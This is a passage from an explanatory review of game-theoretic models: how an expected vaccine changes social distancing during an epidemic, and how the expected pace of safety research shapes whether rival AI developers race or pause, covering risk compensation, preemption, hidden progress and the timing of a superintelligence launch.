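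The shape of the forecast also affected behaviour. With a mean of 20 generations, a sharper forecast led people to distance more strictly and for longer, and at n = 10 they behaved almost as they would with a known date. But the expected share of the population that had not caught the disease by the time the vaccine arrived was almost the same for every shape, because a vague forecast includes a fair chance of a very early vaccine, which would protect many people even if they had been less careful.

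A vaccine that everyone knows will come at generation 100 has no visible effect, because the epidemic will be over by then. But an exponentially distributed arrival time with a mean of 100 generations makes people more careful than no vaccine would, because it gives a 39 percent chance that the vaccine comes within the first 50 generations. For a date this late, the vaguer forecast therefore produces more caution. The duration of the epidemic plays a similar role to the developer's 12-month lead in the previous section, where precision encouraged waiting only if the predicted date fell within the lead.

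Schnyder and colleagues recommend that officials publish vaccine schedules as early and as clearly as possible, because people distance more when they are certain that a vaccine will arrive during the epidemic. If the vaccine will come too late, however, a clear announcement would remove a reason for caution that a vague one would leave in place.

People in the model also keep distancing after the expected date has passed without a vaccine. If the mean arrival time is 20 generations and there is no vaccine by generation 20, they still expect to wait another 20 generations when arrival times are exponentially distributed. Under the n = 40 forecast they expect to wait only two or three more, so they have even more reason to keep distancing.

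### How a discount can make people more careful

A forecast that works like a discount rate can increase caution. This may seem strange, because people usually take precautions for the sake of the future.

This is because avoiding infection today is worth little to a person who will probably catch the disease later anyway. Suppose someone who stays healthy today has an 80 percent chance of a later infection. Leaving aside the cost of further distancing, they expect to lose 320 later instead of 400 now, so L is only 80. If the prospect of a vaccine cuts the chance of later infection to 40 percent, L rises to 240. With 1 percent of the population infected, the person would then lower their k by 1.2 instead of 0.4.

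The effect is large in the model. Without a vaccine, infections peak at about 10 percent of the population. At the peak, each infected person infects exactly one other, so k must be at least 1 and people have lowered it by at most 3. The formula for x then implies that L is at most 60. This means that a person who escapes infection at the peak avoids at most 15 percent of the harm of an infection, because they still face the risk of catching the disease later and the burden of avoiding it.

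The forecast discounts this later harm, which happens only if no vaccine has arrived by then. It does not reduce the harm from an infection today, since a vaccine does not cure people who are already ill. Schnyder and colleagues show that, when the vaccine's arrival time is exponentially distributed, the discount rate rises and so, slightly, does the harm assigned to infection. If the mean arrival time is 20 generations, that harm rises from 400 to 420 per generation, which exactly cancels the extra discounting of an illness in progress.

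By the same mathematics, impatience alone would make people in this model more careful, provided that illness quickly follows exposure. Reluga (2010), in *Game Theory of Social Distancing in Response to an Epidemic*, set the discount rate to zero but expected that a positive rate would reduce the benefits of distancing, because long-term risks would count for less against its immediate burden. In *Social distancing in macroeconomic models*, where an infected person loses the next period's income, distancing increases with patience and decreases with the probability of receiving a vaccination. So forecasting a vaccine encourages caution when the harm from carelessness comes soon and is permanent, and when the vaccine removes a later danger that would have made present caution pointless, but it doesn't do so in every model.

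### Known dates and constant arrival rates

Reluga had already modeled what people would do if everyone knew the vaccine date. People in the model choose how much to spend on distancing each day, with diminishing returns. They don't distance at first, while infections are rare, but they start sooner if the vaccine is due sooner. If it is due early enough, they keep distancing until the day of vaccination.

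Reluga describes a window of opportunity during which mass vaccination can still greatly reduce the cost of the epidemic. The window is longer if few people are infected at the start, and distancing lengthens it by slowing the epidemic. The prospect of a vaccine in turn makes distancing more worthwhile. Without a vaccine, equilibrium distancing in Reluga's model never saves people more than 30 percent of the cost of infection.

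*The Macroeconomics of Epidemics* (Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt, 2021) reached a very different result. In its model, people decide how much to work and consume during an epidemic, and a vaccine or treatment has the same chance of arriving in every period. According to *Great Expectations* (Makris and Toxvaerd, 2020), the prospect of a vaccine or treatment made very little difference to what people did.

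Makris and Toxvaerd point to the constant arrival rate as a central difference from their own model, in which people know when the vaccine will arrive and can see the date getting closer. Schnyder and colleagues attribute the weak effect both to the constant rate, which leaves people very uncertain about the date, and to the average date in that study, which falls around when the epidemic would have ended anyway. Their own model also produces little extra distancing in a similar situation.

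The second reason probably matters more. Schnyder and colleagues found that, with exponentially distributed arrival times, people distanced clearly more as the mean arrival time moved earlier, so a constant arrival rate doesn't by itself make a forecast irrelevant. But this is an inference from a simpler model, in which people choose only how much to distance. Finding a larger effect after moving the arrival date forward in the macroeconomic model would be more convincing. Schnyder and colleagues also note that the prospect of a vaccine changed the best government policy in the macroeconomic study, though it hardly changed what individuals did.

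### Vaccines and treatments

Expecting a treatment affects people's caution differently from expecting a vaccine. Makris and Toxvaerd compared the two in a model where the arrival date is known and both are free and work perfectly. A vaccine protects people who have never caught the disease, while a treatment immediately cures those who have it.

The vaccine arrives on one of three dates: period 60, before infections would have peaked without it; period 80, after that peak; or period 120, when the disease would have practically died out. Arrival in period 120 makes almost no difference. With a vaccine due in period 60 or 80, people distance more throughout the wait than they otherwise would, increase their distancing as the date approaches, and stop when the vaccine arrives.

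With a treatment due on the same dates, people are again more careful early in the epidemic. But they then relax, and by the day the treatment arrives they have stopped distancing altogether.

With the costs used by Schnyder and colleagues, L differs greatly between a vaccine and a treatment just before either arrives. Someone who catches the disease just before the vaccine arrives incurs the full cost of 400, which one more moment of caution would have avoided, so L is 400. If a treatment is due in a tenth of a generation, infection has a cost of only about 38, because the illness will be over so soon. A moment before the treatment arrives, L is practically zero.

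In a column for VoxEU, Makris and Toxvaerd compare distancing to buying a lottery ticket. The prize is the vaccine's protection, and a person wins it only by staying uninfected until the vaccine arrives. When the vaccine is far off, the chance of staying uninfected that long is modest, so distancing is not worth much. As the arrival date gets closer, the odds improve and people are willing to distance more.

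Distancing can fall towards the end, though, because x depends on the infected share as well as on L. If people have already pushed infections down, they can relax even as avoiding infection becomes more valuable. Schnyder and colleagues model a disease that is more contagious and more harmful than in earlier work with known vaccine dates. In their model, people distance strongly and then relax gradually over a long period.

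The same distinction applies to AI. A safety solution is like a treatment for flaws that a company can patch later, so the company has less reason to be careful as the solution gets closer. It is more like a vaccine against an irreversible loss of control, which makes the last months before it arrives the worst time to take a risk.

Makris and Toxvaerd also suggest paying people a reward when they get vaccinated. Only those who have never been infected would qualify, so the payment would encourage caution beforehand as well as vaccination. They describe this as a second-best policy that is simple to run but unlikely to produce the ideal amount of distancing. The policy resembles the earlier example in which a company that had raced would lose access to the safety solution.

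### A planner who decides for everyone

In Makris and Toxvaerd's model, the best policy for a government that takes into account the infections people pass on to each other starts with much more distancing than people would choose for themselves. The government then eases distancing shortly before a vaccine arrives, because its policy has left few infections to avoid. Individuals acting alone would increase their distancing at that point.

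A planner's best policy is harder to determine when a vaccine's arrival date is uncertain. *Optimal social distancing and the economics of uncertain vaccine arrival* (Iverson, Karp and Peri, 2022) found that a later expected arrival can make the best policy either stricter or looser, because distancing has two consequences for the future.

Distancing leaves fewer people infected, which means fewer new infections later. An early vaccine shortens the period in which society enjoys this benefit, and so weakens the case for distancing. But distancing also leaves more people susceptible, and they could fuel another wave. An early vaccine would protect them before that happened, which strengthens the case for distancing.

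To see which effect is larger, Iverson and colleagues solved their model for more than 1,000 combinations of assumptions, using mean vaccine arrival times of 52 and 182 weeks. If distancing is expensive, or the planner places a relatively low value on preventing deaths, the best policy allows a moderate number of infections, and an earlier vaccine makes that policy stricter. An earlier vaccine makes the best policy looser only where that policy keeps infections close to zero. They thought the United States in early 2021 belonged to the first group, and countries such as New Zealand and Vietnam to the second.

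They also simulated a temporary increase in distancing when the vaccine took 156 weeks to arrive on average. Deaths fell substantially at first, then rose above their original path by a smaller amount but for longer, as some of the people who had avoided infection caught the disease later. An earlier vaccine would have prevented more of these later deaths.

When Iverson and colleagues assessed the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 proposal to shield the most vulnerable and let everyone else return to normal life, the results depended heavily on when a vaccine was expected. With a mean arrival time of two years, the proposal did about as well as the best policy that applies the same rules to everyone. With a mean of six months, it led to about 900,000 more deaths and more than $3 trillion in additional total costs. Arrival means that the vaccine has been developed and widely distributed,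 according to CU Boulder's *Strict social distancing complements quick vaccine deployment, researchers find* (2021).

In *Protecting the Vulnerable during a Pandemic with Uncertain Vaccine Arrival and Reinfection* (2020), Iverson, Karp and Peri also compared three forecasts of when a vaccine would arrive: a known date, an exponential distribution, and a distribution whose arrival rate first rises and then falls. When the vaccine was expected within a year and a half, the best policy was largely the same for all three. For longer waits, it depended on the forecast's shape as well as its mean.

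This fits the approximation in the previous section, where the mean matters most for short waits and the shape matters more for long ones. It fits less well with the finding that individuals distance differently under sharp and vague forecasts even when the mean is only 20 generations, which is well under a year and a half if a generation lasts a week or two. The two studies differ in who makes the decision, in their costs, and in how they model the disease, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

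Other planning models suggest that the response to a forecast can be abrupt. *Optimal non-pharmaceutical pandemic response strategies depend critically on time horizons and costs* finds that, when the end date is known, the best strategy switches quickly from slowing the spread of the disease to suppressing it as the wait gets shorter. In *Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement* (2021), the advantage of the best lockdown over voluntary behaviour shrinks as the expected wait grows to about a year, then increases for longer waits. If the vaccine is likely to be very late, the planner encourages activity until the population reaches herd immunity and discourages it afterwards.

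### What the models assume

Schnyder and colleagues assume the vaccine is free, works perfectly and reaches everyone at once. With a less effective vaccine, people would have less to gain from staying uninfected until it arrives. Makris and Toxvaerd conclude that this would reduce distancing beforehand, and that a useless vaccine would have no effect on distancing. For an imperfect treatment, they could not determine the direction of the effect in general. Gori and Manfredi also find that a vaccine's effectiveness can change a planner's best policy before the vaccine arrives.

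The price of a vaccine matters for similar reasons. Reluga notes that a cost of vaccination would reduce the benefits of distancing. In *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization* (Liu and Dayanıklı, 2026), people choose how much to socialise and whether to pay for vaccination. In equilibrium, they get vaccinated up to a certain time and then stop. Vaccination in this model is therefore a decision people make during the epidemic rather than a single event that ends the danger for everyone.

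The arrival date also comes from outside the model, so people can't bring it forward. In *Taming the spread of an epidemics by lockdown policies* (2020), the vaccine arrives at an exponential random time that is independent of the epidemic. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is convenient, because the planner's problem then doesn't depend on the calendar date and is much easier to solve. It outlines a more realistic version in which the planner can observe technological progress, and leaves to future work the case in which the planner also funds research that makes a vaccine more likely. Research spending would then compete with distancing as a way to reduce harm, and the forecast would depend partly on the planner's choices.

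The model also assumes a very large population, so each person can treat the epidemic as given and has no reason to consider how others will react to their behaviour. This would be a poor description of a race between a few AI companies. People in the model are also identical and share the same forecast.

Some results depend on smaller details. In the main model, only susceptible people lose utility from distancing, whereas *Nash epidemics* (2024) assumes everyone does, since people may not know whether they are infected. *Understanding Nash epidemics* derives an exact solution for the equilibrium in which distancing is proportional to both the number of current cases and the utility lost from infection.

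*Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (Olson and Reluga, 2026) studies an epidemic of fixed length in which infected people never recover and the cost of distancing rises linearly above a threshold. In equilibrium, people wait and see for a while, then abruptly lock down completely. This is also the best public policy, so the usual conflict between individual and collective interests disappears in this special case.

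The people in these models all calculate their best response correctly, but real people may not. *Anticipation of COVID-19 Vaccines Reduces Social Distancing* (Andersson, Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey experiment in which information about the coming vaccines made people less willing to keep their distance. Schnyder and colleagues predict the opposite for an early vaccine.

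## Game theory of AI races in which safety catches up

An AI company with one or two serious rivals has to consider how they will react to its choices, unlike a person in a large epidemic, who can ignore how others will react. If the company slows down, a rival may slow down too, or may try to overtake it. The companies' willingness to hold back also depends partly on how fast safety research catches up with the technology. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh make this speed one of the main quantities in their model.

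### A safety threshold that moves

Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is its total past development. A safety threshold marks how much capability current safety research can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. If g is 0.5, safety research takes two years to cover what a firm can develop in one year at full speed.

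The risk of catastrophe depends only on the more capable firm. There is no risk while that firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms face a catastrophe hazard that stays the same or rises as the distance D above the threshold grows. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

After a pause, the danger remains until safety catches up with the systems that the leader has already built. If the leader pauses at distance D, this takes D/g. A firm that is one year of full-speed progress ahead has to wait 15 months if g is 0.8 and two years if g is 0.5. So g serves as the forecast in this model, and D/g is the time until the solution arrives.

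The date at which safety catches up depends on what the firms do, unlike the vaccine date in the epidemic models. Each extra month of development at full speed delays the catch-up by 1/g months, or two months if g is 0.5.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, so it is proportional to exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability). Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. The firms discount future profits at a rate r, which must be larger than α − β, or an endless race without a disaster would be infinitely valuable.

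### When racing and pacing are equilibria

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms always develop at full speed. Under pacing, when the firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold, both advance at speed g so that neither gets ahead of safety. If one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up, and the leader chooses when, if ever, to slow down and let it.

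The equilibria studied are Markov perfect, meaning that each firm's choice depends only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold, and is best from every possible position, including those the firms never reach.

Their main result, Theorem 1, uses an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, possibly changing, hazard. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the effective hazard is simply that hazard. The theorem has three cases:

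- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing a joint race with joint pacing. Profits grow at α − β if both firms race and at g(α − β) if both pace, so racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate. The hazard offsets this growth as a discount rate does, so both firms prefer a joint race if the hazard is smaller than the extra growth. A firm that races alone does at least as well as it would in a joint race, because a slower rival takes less of its profit and adds nothing to the danger. Neither firm would therefore keep pacing.

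The upper cutoff concerns a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does. The rival's progress harms the leader equally whether the leader races or slows down. By pacing along the threshold, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. If the hazard exceeds the lost growth, the leader is better off slowing down even though its lead shrinks.

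Between the two cutoffs, pacing is worthwhile only if the rival also paces. In one of the paper's examples, a leader level with the safety threshold can let its rival catch up. Both are safe from then on if the rival then paces too. But if the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its current profit from slowing down, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately.

For a fuller example, take α = 2, β = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.3, and let one unit of time be ten years. A firm's own development at full speed then raises its profit at a rate of 20 percent a year, while a racing rival lowers it at 10 percent a year. The hazard above the threshold is 3 percent a year. With a discount rate of 15 percent a year, the values of the different choices, in years of current profit, are:

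| Speed of safety (g) | Lower and upper cutoffs | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces while rival races | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 12.5 | 14.3 | 11.1 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 14.3 | Pacing only |

The values for a leader that paces while its rival races are based on the rival never catching up. If the rival does catch up, the leader gains or loses less from pacing, but the better choice stays the same.

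At g = 0.5, the firms would rather race together than pace together. At g = 0.8, pacing together is worth almost two years of profit more than racing together, but a leader that paces against a rival set on racing does worse than if it had raced, so each firm needs to expect the other to pace. At g = 0.9, a leader prefers to pace even if its rival doesn't. Pacing becomes an equilibrium at g = 0.7, and racing stops being one just above g = 0.85.

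The "pacing only" result does not rule out two firms that never open up a lead racing each other into a disaster. If the firms are exactly level and both are racing, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the other firm's systems would still be ahead of safety. Racing is not an equilibrium because it also requires a firm with a lead to keep racing, and such a firm would rather pace.

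### Threats and taking turns

Firms may also base their choices on past behavior. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both could pace until one of them stops pacing, and then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing only where joint pacing is worth at least as much as a joint race. This condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, so the threat doesn't make pacing possible at g = 0.5.

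If the hazard is low and firms discount the future enough, a joint race is the only possible outcome when they start level with each other and with safety. This holds even if they can reward or punish past behaviour. In the example with g = 0.5, the discount rate would have to exceed 47 percent a year.

The firms can also cooperate at the expense of safety. When racing and pacing are both equilibria and the discount rate plus the hazard is less than α, both firms can expect more profit from taking turns to race than from pacing, because each gets periods of high profit as the clear leader while the other waits. But the firm whose turn it is runs ahead of safety and exposes both to a disaster. The example with g = 0.8 meets the conditions for this arrangement.

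### How far ahead is too far

Firms that would pace their development if they were at the threshold may refuse to pause if they are already well above it. During a pause, they give up growth and still face the hazard until safety catches up. The longer that takes, the less the eventual safe position is worth to them today.

In the example with g = 0.8, two firms that are level with each other will pause together if they are no more than about 12 months of full-speed progress ahead of safety, and will race if they are further ahead. The longest wait they accept is 15 months. With g = 0.9, they will pause from up to 28 months ahead and wait up to 31 months. Doubling the discount rate to 30 percent a year reduces the longest acceptable wait to about 5 months with g = 0.8 and about 10 months with g = 0.9.

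These limits resemble the longest waits in the earlier example of two developers who could wait together. They also mean that a forecast can come too late to encourage restraint. Suppose the firms learn that safety research is moving faster than they thought, at 0.8 instead of 0.5. A joint pause becomes possible if they are six months ahead of safety, but they keep racing if they are three years ahead.

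If the hazard is constant, a leader with a rival behind it either slows down at once or races forever. If the hazard rises with distance, the leader may prefer to race a little further before pausing, even when it expects to let its rival catch up eventually. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader does this at g = 0.9. There can therefore be a period of added risk even when safety progress is fast and the leader is willing to pause.

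### Faster safety, patience and gradual risk

When safety progresses faster, pacing is generally an equilibrium in at least as many cases as before, and racing is an equilibrium in no more. Racing becomes less dangerous because a racing firm gets ahead of safety more slowly. But a firm also gives up less by pacing along the threshold, because the threshold rises faster. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this second effect is at least as large as the first if each further step above the threshold adds no more to the hazard than the one before.

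A lower discount rate also favours pacing, provided the hazard rises with distance above the threshold. A race is then most dangerous in its later years, when the firms are far above the threshold, and patient firms give those years more weight. In the epidemic model, by contrast, impatience alone made people more careful. If the hazard in the AI model is constant, the discount rate doesn't affect the two cutoffs, but it still affects how long firms above the threshold will wait.

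With a constant hazard, racing disappears once safety progress is almost as fast as full-speed development, because both cutoffs fall to zero as g approaches 1. Racing can continue even then if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

Suppose α and β are as before and the discount rate is 30 percent a year. At g = 0.5, racing remains an equilibrium if being one year of progress ahead of safety creates a hazard of up to about 7.5 percent a year. The limit is about 4.8 percent at g = 0.9 and falls only to 4 percent as g approaches 1. When safety moves that fast, firms gain little by racing instead of pacing, but racing also takes a long time to become dangerous. Even very fast safety progress therefore doesn't guarantee that the firms will stay within the threshold.

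Whether better safety research can end a race depends on how risk rises at the threshold where AI becomes dangerous. If crossing the threshold immediately creates a substantial risk, fast enough progress on safety removes the incentive to race. If the risk builds gradually, firms may keep racing because each small step beyond the threshold seems worth the small risk it adds.

### Hidden progress

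The model so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress as it happens, but AI companies also have internal systems that outsiders can't see. Another version of the model adds a lag before a new system becomes visible, and the system affects profits and risk only from that point. A firm that races secretly can build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

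Hidden progress matters most when the hazard is between the two cutoffs, because pacing can then be an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. Below the lower cutoff, pacing can't be an equilibrium however short the lag is, and above the upper cutoff, it can be one at any lag.

In the example with a constant hazard and a discount rate of 15 percent a year, pacing survives a detection lag of up to about nine years at g = 0.8. The limit falls to just under three years at g = 0.75, 11 months at 0.72, and about five months at 0.71. The exact figures depend on the example's invented inputs, but a modest slowdown in safety research can mean that an agreement survives only if detection is much faster.

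In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, solving safety sooner meant that defection had to be detected faster, because the solution ended the firms' relationship. Here, the firms keep competing as safety improves, and faster safety progress makes continued pacing more valuable. A forecast that safety will be solved early can therefore strengthen or weaken an agreement, depending on whether the firms will still need each other's restraint afterwards.

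Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could track that progress from inside the companies.

### When nobody knows how fast safety will move

All these results assume the firms know g. Since the threshold rises at a constant speed, they can predict exactly when safety will reach any level of capability. The model therefore shows how firms respond to faster or slower safety progress, but not how they respond to a less certain forecast with the same average date.

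A small change to the example gives a rough idea of what uncertainty might do. Suppose two level firms above the threshold can pause, but the time until safety catches up is exponentially distributed. Once it does, they pace at the known speed g. If they race instead, they stay ahead of safety and get the same value as before.

With a discount rate of 15 percent a year and g = 0.8, a joint pause is better than a joint race if the wait is known and lasts up to 15 months, or if it is uncertain and has a mean of up to 17 months. With g = 0.9, these limits rise to 31 and 40 months. The limits are higher for uncertain waits for the same reason as in the simpler waiting game. The calculation compares only these two joint plans, and leaves out what the firms might learn during the pause and whether one of them would break it.

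There appears to be no published model of an AI race in which safety is solved at a random time and the forecast of that time can be any probability distribution, whether narrow, wide or lopsided. The closest is the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), in which two rival states learn to use a dangerous technology safely at random times, with a constant chance of progress in each period.

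### How safer technology can increase the risk

Each state in this model has one of three levels of knowledge. At level 3, it has fully mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. At lower levels, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version offers a better chance of winning the race but a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

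Winning is worth 0, losing −e, and a disaster −1. The e stands for enmity, as in the early model by Armstrong and colleagues, but here it is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A state at level 2 needs one more advance to master the technology, and a state at level 1 needs two. With a 25 percent chance of an advance in each period, the average waits are four and eight periods. The forecast for the level 1 state is shaped much like a two-stage Erlang distribution. But the first state to master the technology also wins the race, so its rival has no reason to look forward to that date. A published safety solution that both states could use would create different incentives.

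Stafford and colleagues find that making the most powerful version safer can increase the overall chance of disaster. This is risk compensation, in which people use a technology less carefully because it is safer. A state that would have chosen the weaker version, or waited, may now deploy the powerful one, which pressures its rival to do the same.

Applying the numbers from their low-enmity example to two states at level 2 shows how large the effect can be. Enmity is 0.3, the chance of an advance is 25 percent per period, and deploying the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. Deployment has no effect 50 percent of the time with the weaker version and 5 percent of the time with the powerful one.

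If the powerful version carries a 22 percent risk of disaster, the states can settle on using the weaker version, and the overall chance of disaster is about 9 percent. If research lowers the powerful version's risk to 20 percent, each state does best by deploying it, whichever version its rival deploys. Waiting together isn't an equilibrium either, because each state would gain by deploying the weaker version first. In the only equilibrium left, both states deploy the powerful version, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 21 percent. Research would have to lower the powerful version's risk to about 8 percent to make the race as safe as it was when that risk was 22 percent.

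In the same low-enmity example, Stafford and colleagues find that when one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, both always deploy their most powerful version if its risk is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can hold back. Above 20 percent, the leader can also wait, and both choose the weaker version if they reach the same level. These are the least dangerous equilibria, so real states that failed to coordinate could do worse.

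The reversal happens only under some conditions. For two evenly matched states, Stafford and colleagues prove that it occurs if the weaker version is moderately effective and carries a low enough risk. Safety improvements are more likely to backfire when enmity is low, because the states are then being cautious and can become less so. Very hostile states may already be deploying their most powerful versions, in which case making those versions safer reduces the risk. Lower enmity itself never increases the risk in the least dangerous equilibrium.

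The expected date of mastery has a much smaller effect in the example with two states that are level. Raising the chance of an advance from 1 to 75 percent per period lowers the risk at which they can settle on the weaker version only from about 22 to 20 percent, so expecting mastery sooner makes them slightly more careful. The effect is small because a state that deploys usually wins or causes a disaster within a period or two, which leaves little time for further research. The model also has no ordinary discounting, so the main drawback of waiting is that the rival may win first.

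When the race has a clear leader, a state that is behind may take more risks than it would if it caught up, because it expects its rival to master the technology first and so gains little by waiting. It may deploy immediately if enmity is high and its less advanced technology has a reasonable chance of success, but it holds back if it has little chance of winning even by cutting corners.

Stafford and colleagues also consider a version in which no level of knowledge is completely safe. This weakens the reason to wait, but the main results are similar, so risk compensation doesn't depend on the prospect of a complete solution. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to hold back small improvements until they can make a powerful technology much safer, or to improve weaker versions that states might use instead.

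### A catastrophe that cancels out

The 2026 revision of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about waiting. In its model, two players can each deploy human-level AI, and the first to do so takes most or all of the prize. If the system turns out unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe.

The chance that deployment is safe after t years of research is 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is the speed at which the players learn about safety. This is also the probability that a safety solution has arrived by year t if its arrival time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1/λ years. In the model, though, the players know this probability but can't observe whether a solution has arrived before they decide.

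Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, each player loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the expected time until safety is solved, 1/λ, is three years. After one year, deployment has a 28 percent chance of being safe. A player that deploys then expects to lose 125, but it expects to lose 143 if its rival deploys instead, so each would rather go first.

A worse catastrophe doesn't change this, because it harms the leader and the follower equally. If the loss were 400 instead of 200, the expected losses from leading and following would both rise by 143, and going first would still be better by 18. In a winner-takes-all race, the players deploy once the prize exceeds the cost of deployment divided by the chance that it is safe. That threshold is 35 in this example.

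Faster safety research lowers that threshold. If 1/λ were six years instead of three, the prize would have to exceed 65 before either player wanted to deploy first after a year. A more optimistic safety forecast therefore makes pre-emption attractive for smaller prizes, but it also makes deployment less dangerous. The prize needed to justify deployment, counting the player's own loss from a catastrophe, falls from about 1,170 to 540, so players deploy at an expected loss over a much narrower range of prizes.

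The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, its rival deploys immediately, with the same risk. If both could instead wait until year three, the chance of safe deployment would be 63 percent. Ignoring discounting, the leader would expect to lose 20 and the follower 74, so even the follower would be better off than a leader who deployed in year one. Waiting would help both players a lot in this example, but only if both did it.

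In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses can reduce the danger, because the hazard depends on the most capable system. The risk of catastrophe therefore doesn't cancel out of the leader's decision, and a higher hazard favours restraint. The same is true in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), where two states choose whether to pause or to race towards AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, while a state that pauses takes the greatest possible care.

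Roussel and colleagues find that both states prefer to pause if losing control of the AI would be harmful enough. If it would be less harmful, the outcome depends on how close the states are in the race. Two evenly matched states may race because each fears the other will gain an advantage. With a larger gap, the leader may pause while its rival races in the hope of overtaking it. In some cases, joint pausing and joint racing are both equilibria, so each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to pause.

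The disagreement is therefore about whether one player's restraint changes the chance of a catastrophe. Holding back achieves little if a rival is ready to deploy an equally dangerous system tomorrow, but it may achieve a lot if the rival is months behind or would respond by holding back too.

The same difference affects how useful it is to see a rival's progress. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reliable monitoring lets a leader wait if its rival is far from being able to deploy, but a player that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system first. Monitoring helps more consistently in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both firms keep earning profits and can respond to each other over time. The suggested remedy for the rush is to share the prize, because an equal split would remove the incentive to deploy first.

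Different beliefs about safety can strengthen the incentive to race. Suppose a player thinks its own system is ten percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's. The risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out when the player compares going first with letting its rival go first. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 200, going first becomes more attractive by 20. The more this player fears a catastrophe, the stronger its reason to race. Two players who each expect to solve safety before the other could both see deployment as the responsible choice.

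### When the prize is far away

A developer's willingness to slow down for safety also depends on how long the race will last. *To regulate or not* models a race in which developers earn a small benefit in each round, and the first to finish every round wins a large prize. Safe developers pay an extra cost and work more slowly. Unsafe developers risk a disaster in which they lose everything they have earned. Developers tend to imitate whoever is doing well, so successful strategies spread.

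In the main example, the prize is worth 10,000, the benefit available in each round is 4, and unsafe developers work one and a half times as fast. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, which outweighs everything else, so unsafe development spreads even if it carries a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize adds only 0.01 per round. Keeping the regular benefits then matters much more than speed, so safe developers take over, along with those who start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

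In short races, developers as a group do better by working safely if the risk of disaster from unsafe work is above 33 percent. But safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, competition leads developers to take risks that leave them worse off on average. Below 33 percent, unsafe work gives developers a higher average payoff, so a rule requiring safe work would make them worse off on average.

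This model has no future safety solution, but its results matter for how developers might respond to one. A forecast that safety will be solved in three years may encourage a developer to wait if the developer expects the race to last for decades, but may have little effect if the developer expects a rival to win next year. If AI systems started to speed up research of every kind, developers might expect safety to be solved sooner and still become less careful, because they would also expect the race to end sooner.

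## Numerical models of how much delay safety progress justifies

Fudenberg and Koh worked out when two firms would slow down for safety. How long a delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous an early system would be, how quickly research lowers the danger, and what people lose by waiting. The simplest case has one decision-maker with no rivals.

### One decision-maker

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to having a risky operation for a fatal illness. A more skilful surgeon may be available next year, but the patient could die before then. The illness stands for ordinary mortality, about 170,000 deaths a day, which a successful superintelligence might largely prevent.

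Without superintelligence, people in the model have an average of 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, they would permanently have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everybody. If the choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of failure was below 97 percent.

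Waiting makes more sense once safety research can lower that risk. Each year of delay costs the lives of about 2.5 percent of the people who might have benefited. If the risk falls at a constant rate k, the planner does best to launch when it reaches

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, k is about 0.105 and the planner launches at a risk of about 19 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes 9.4 years. These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

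| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
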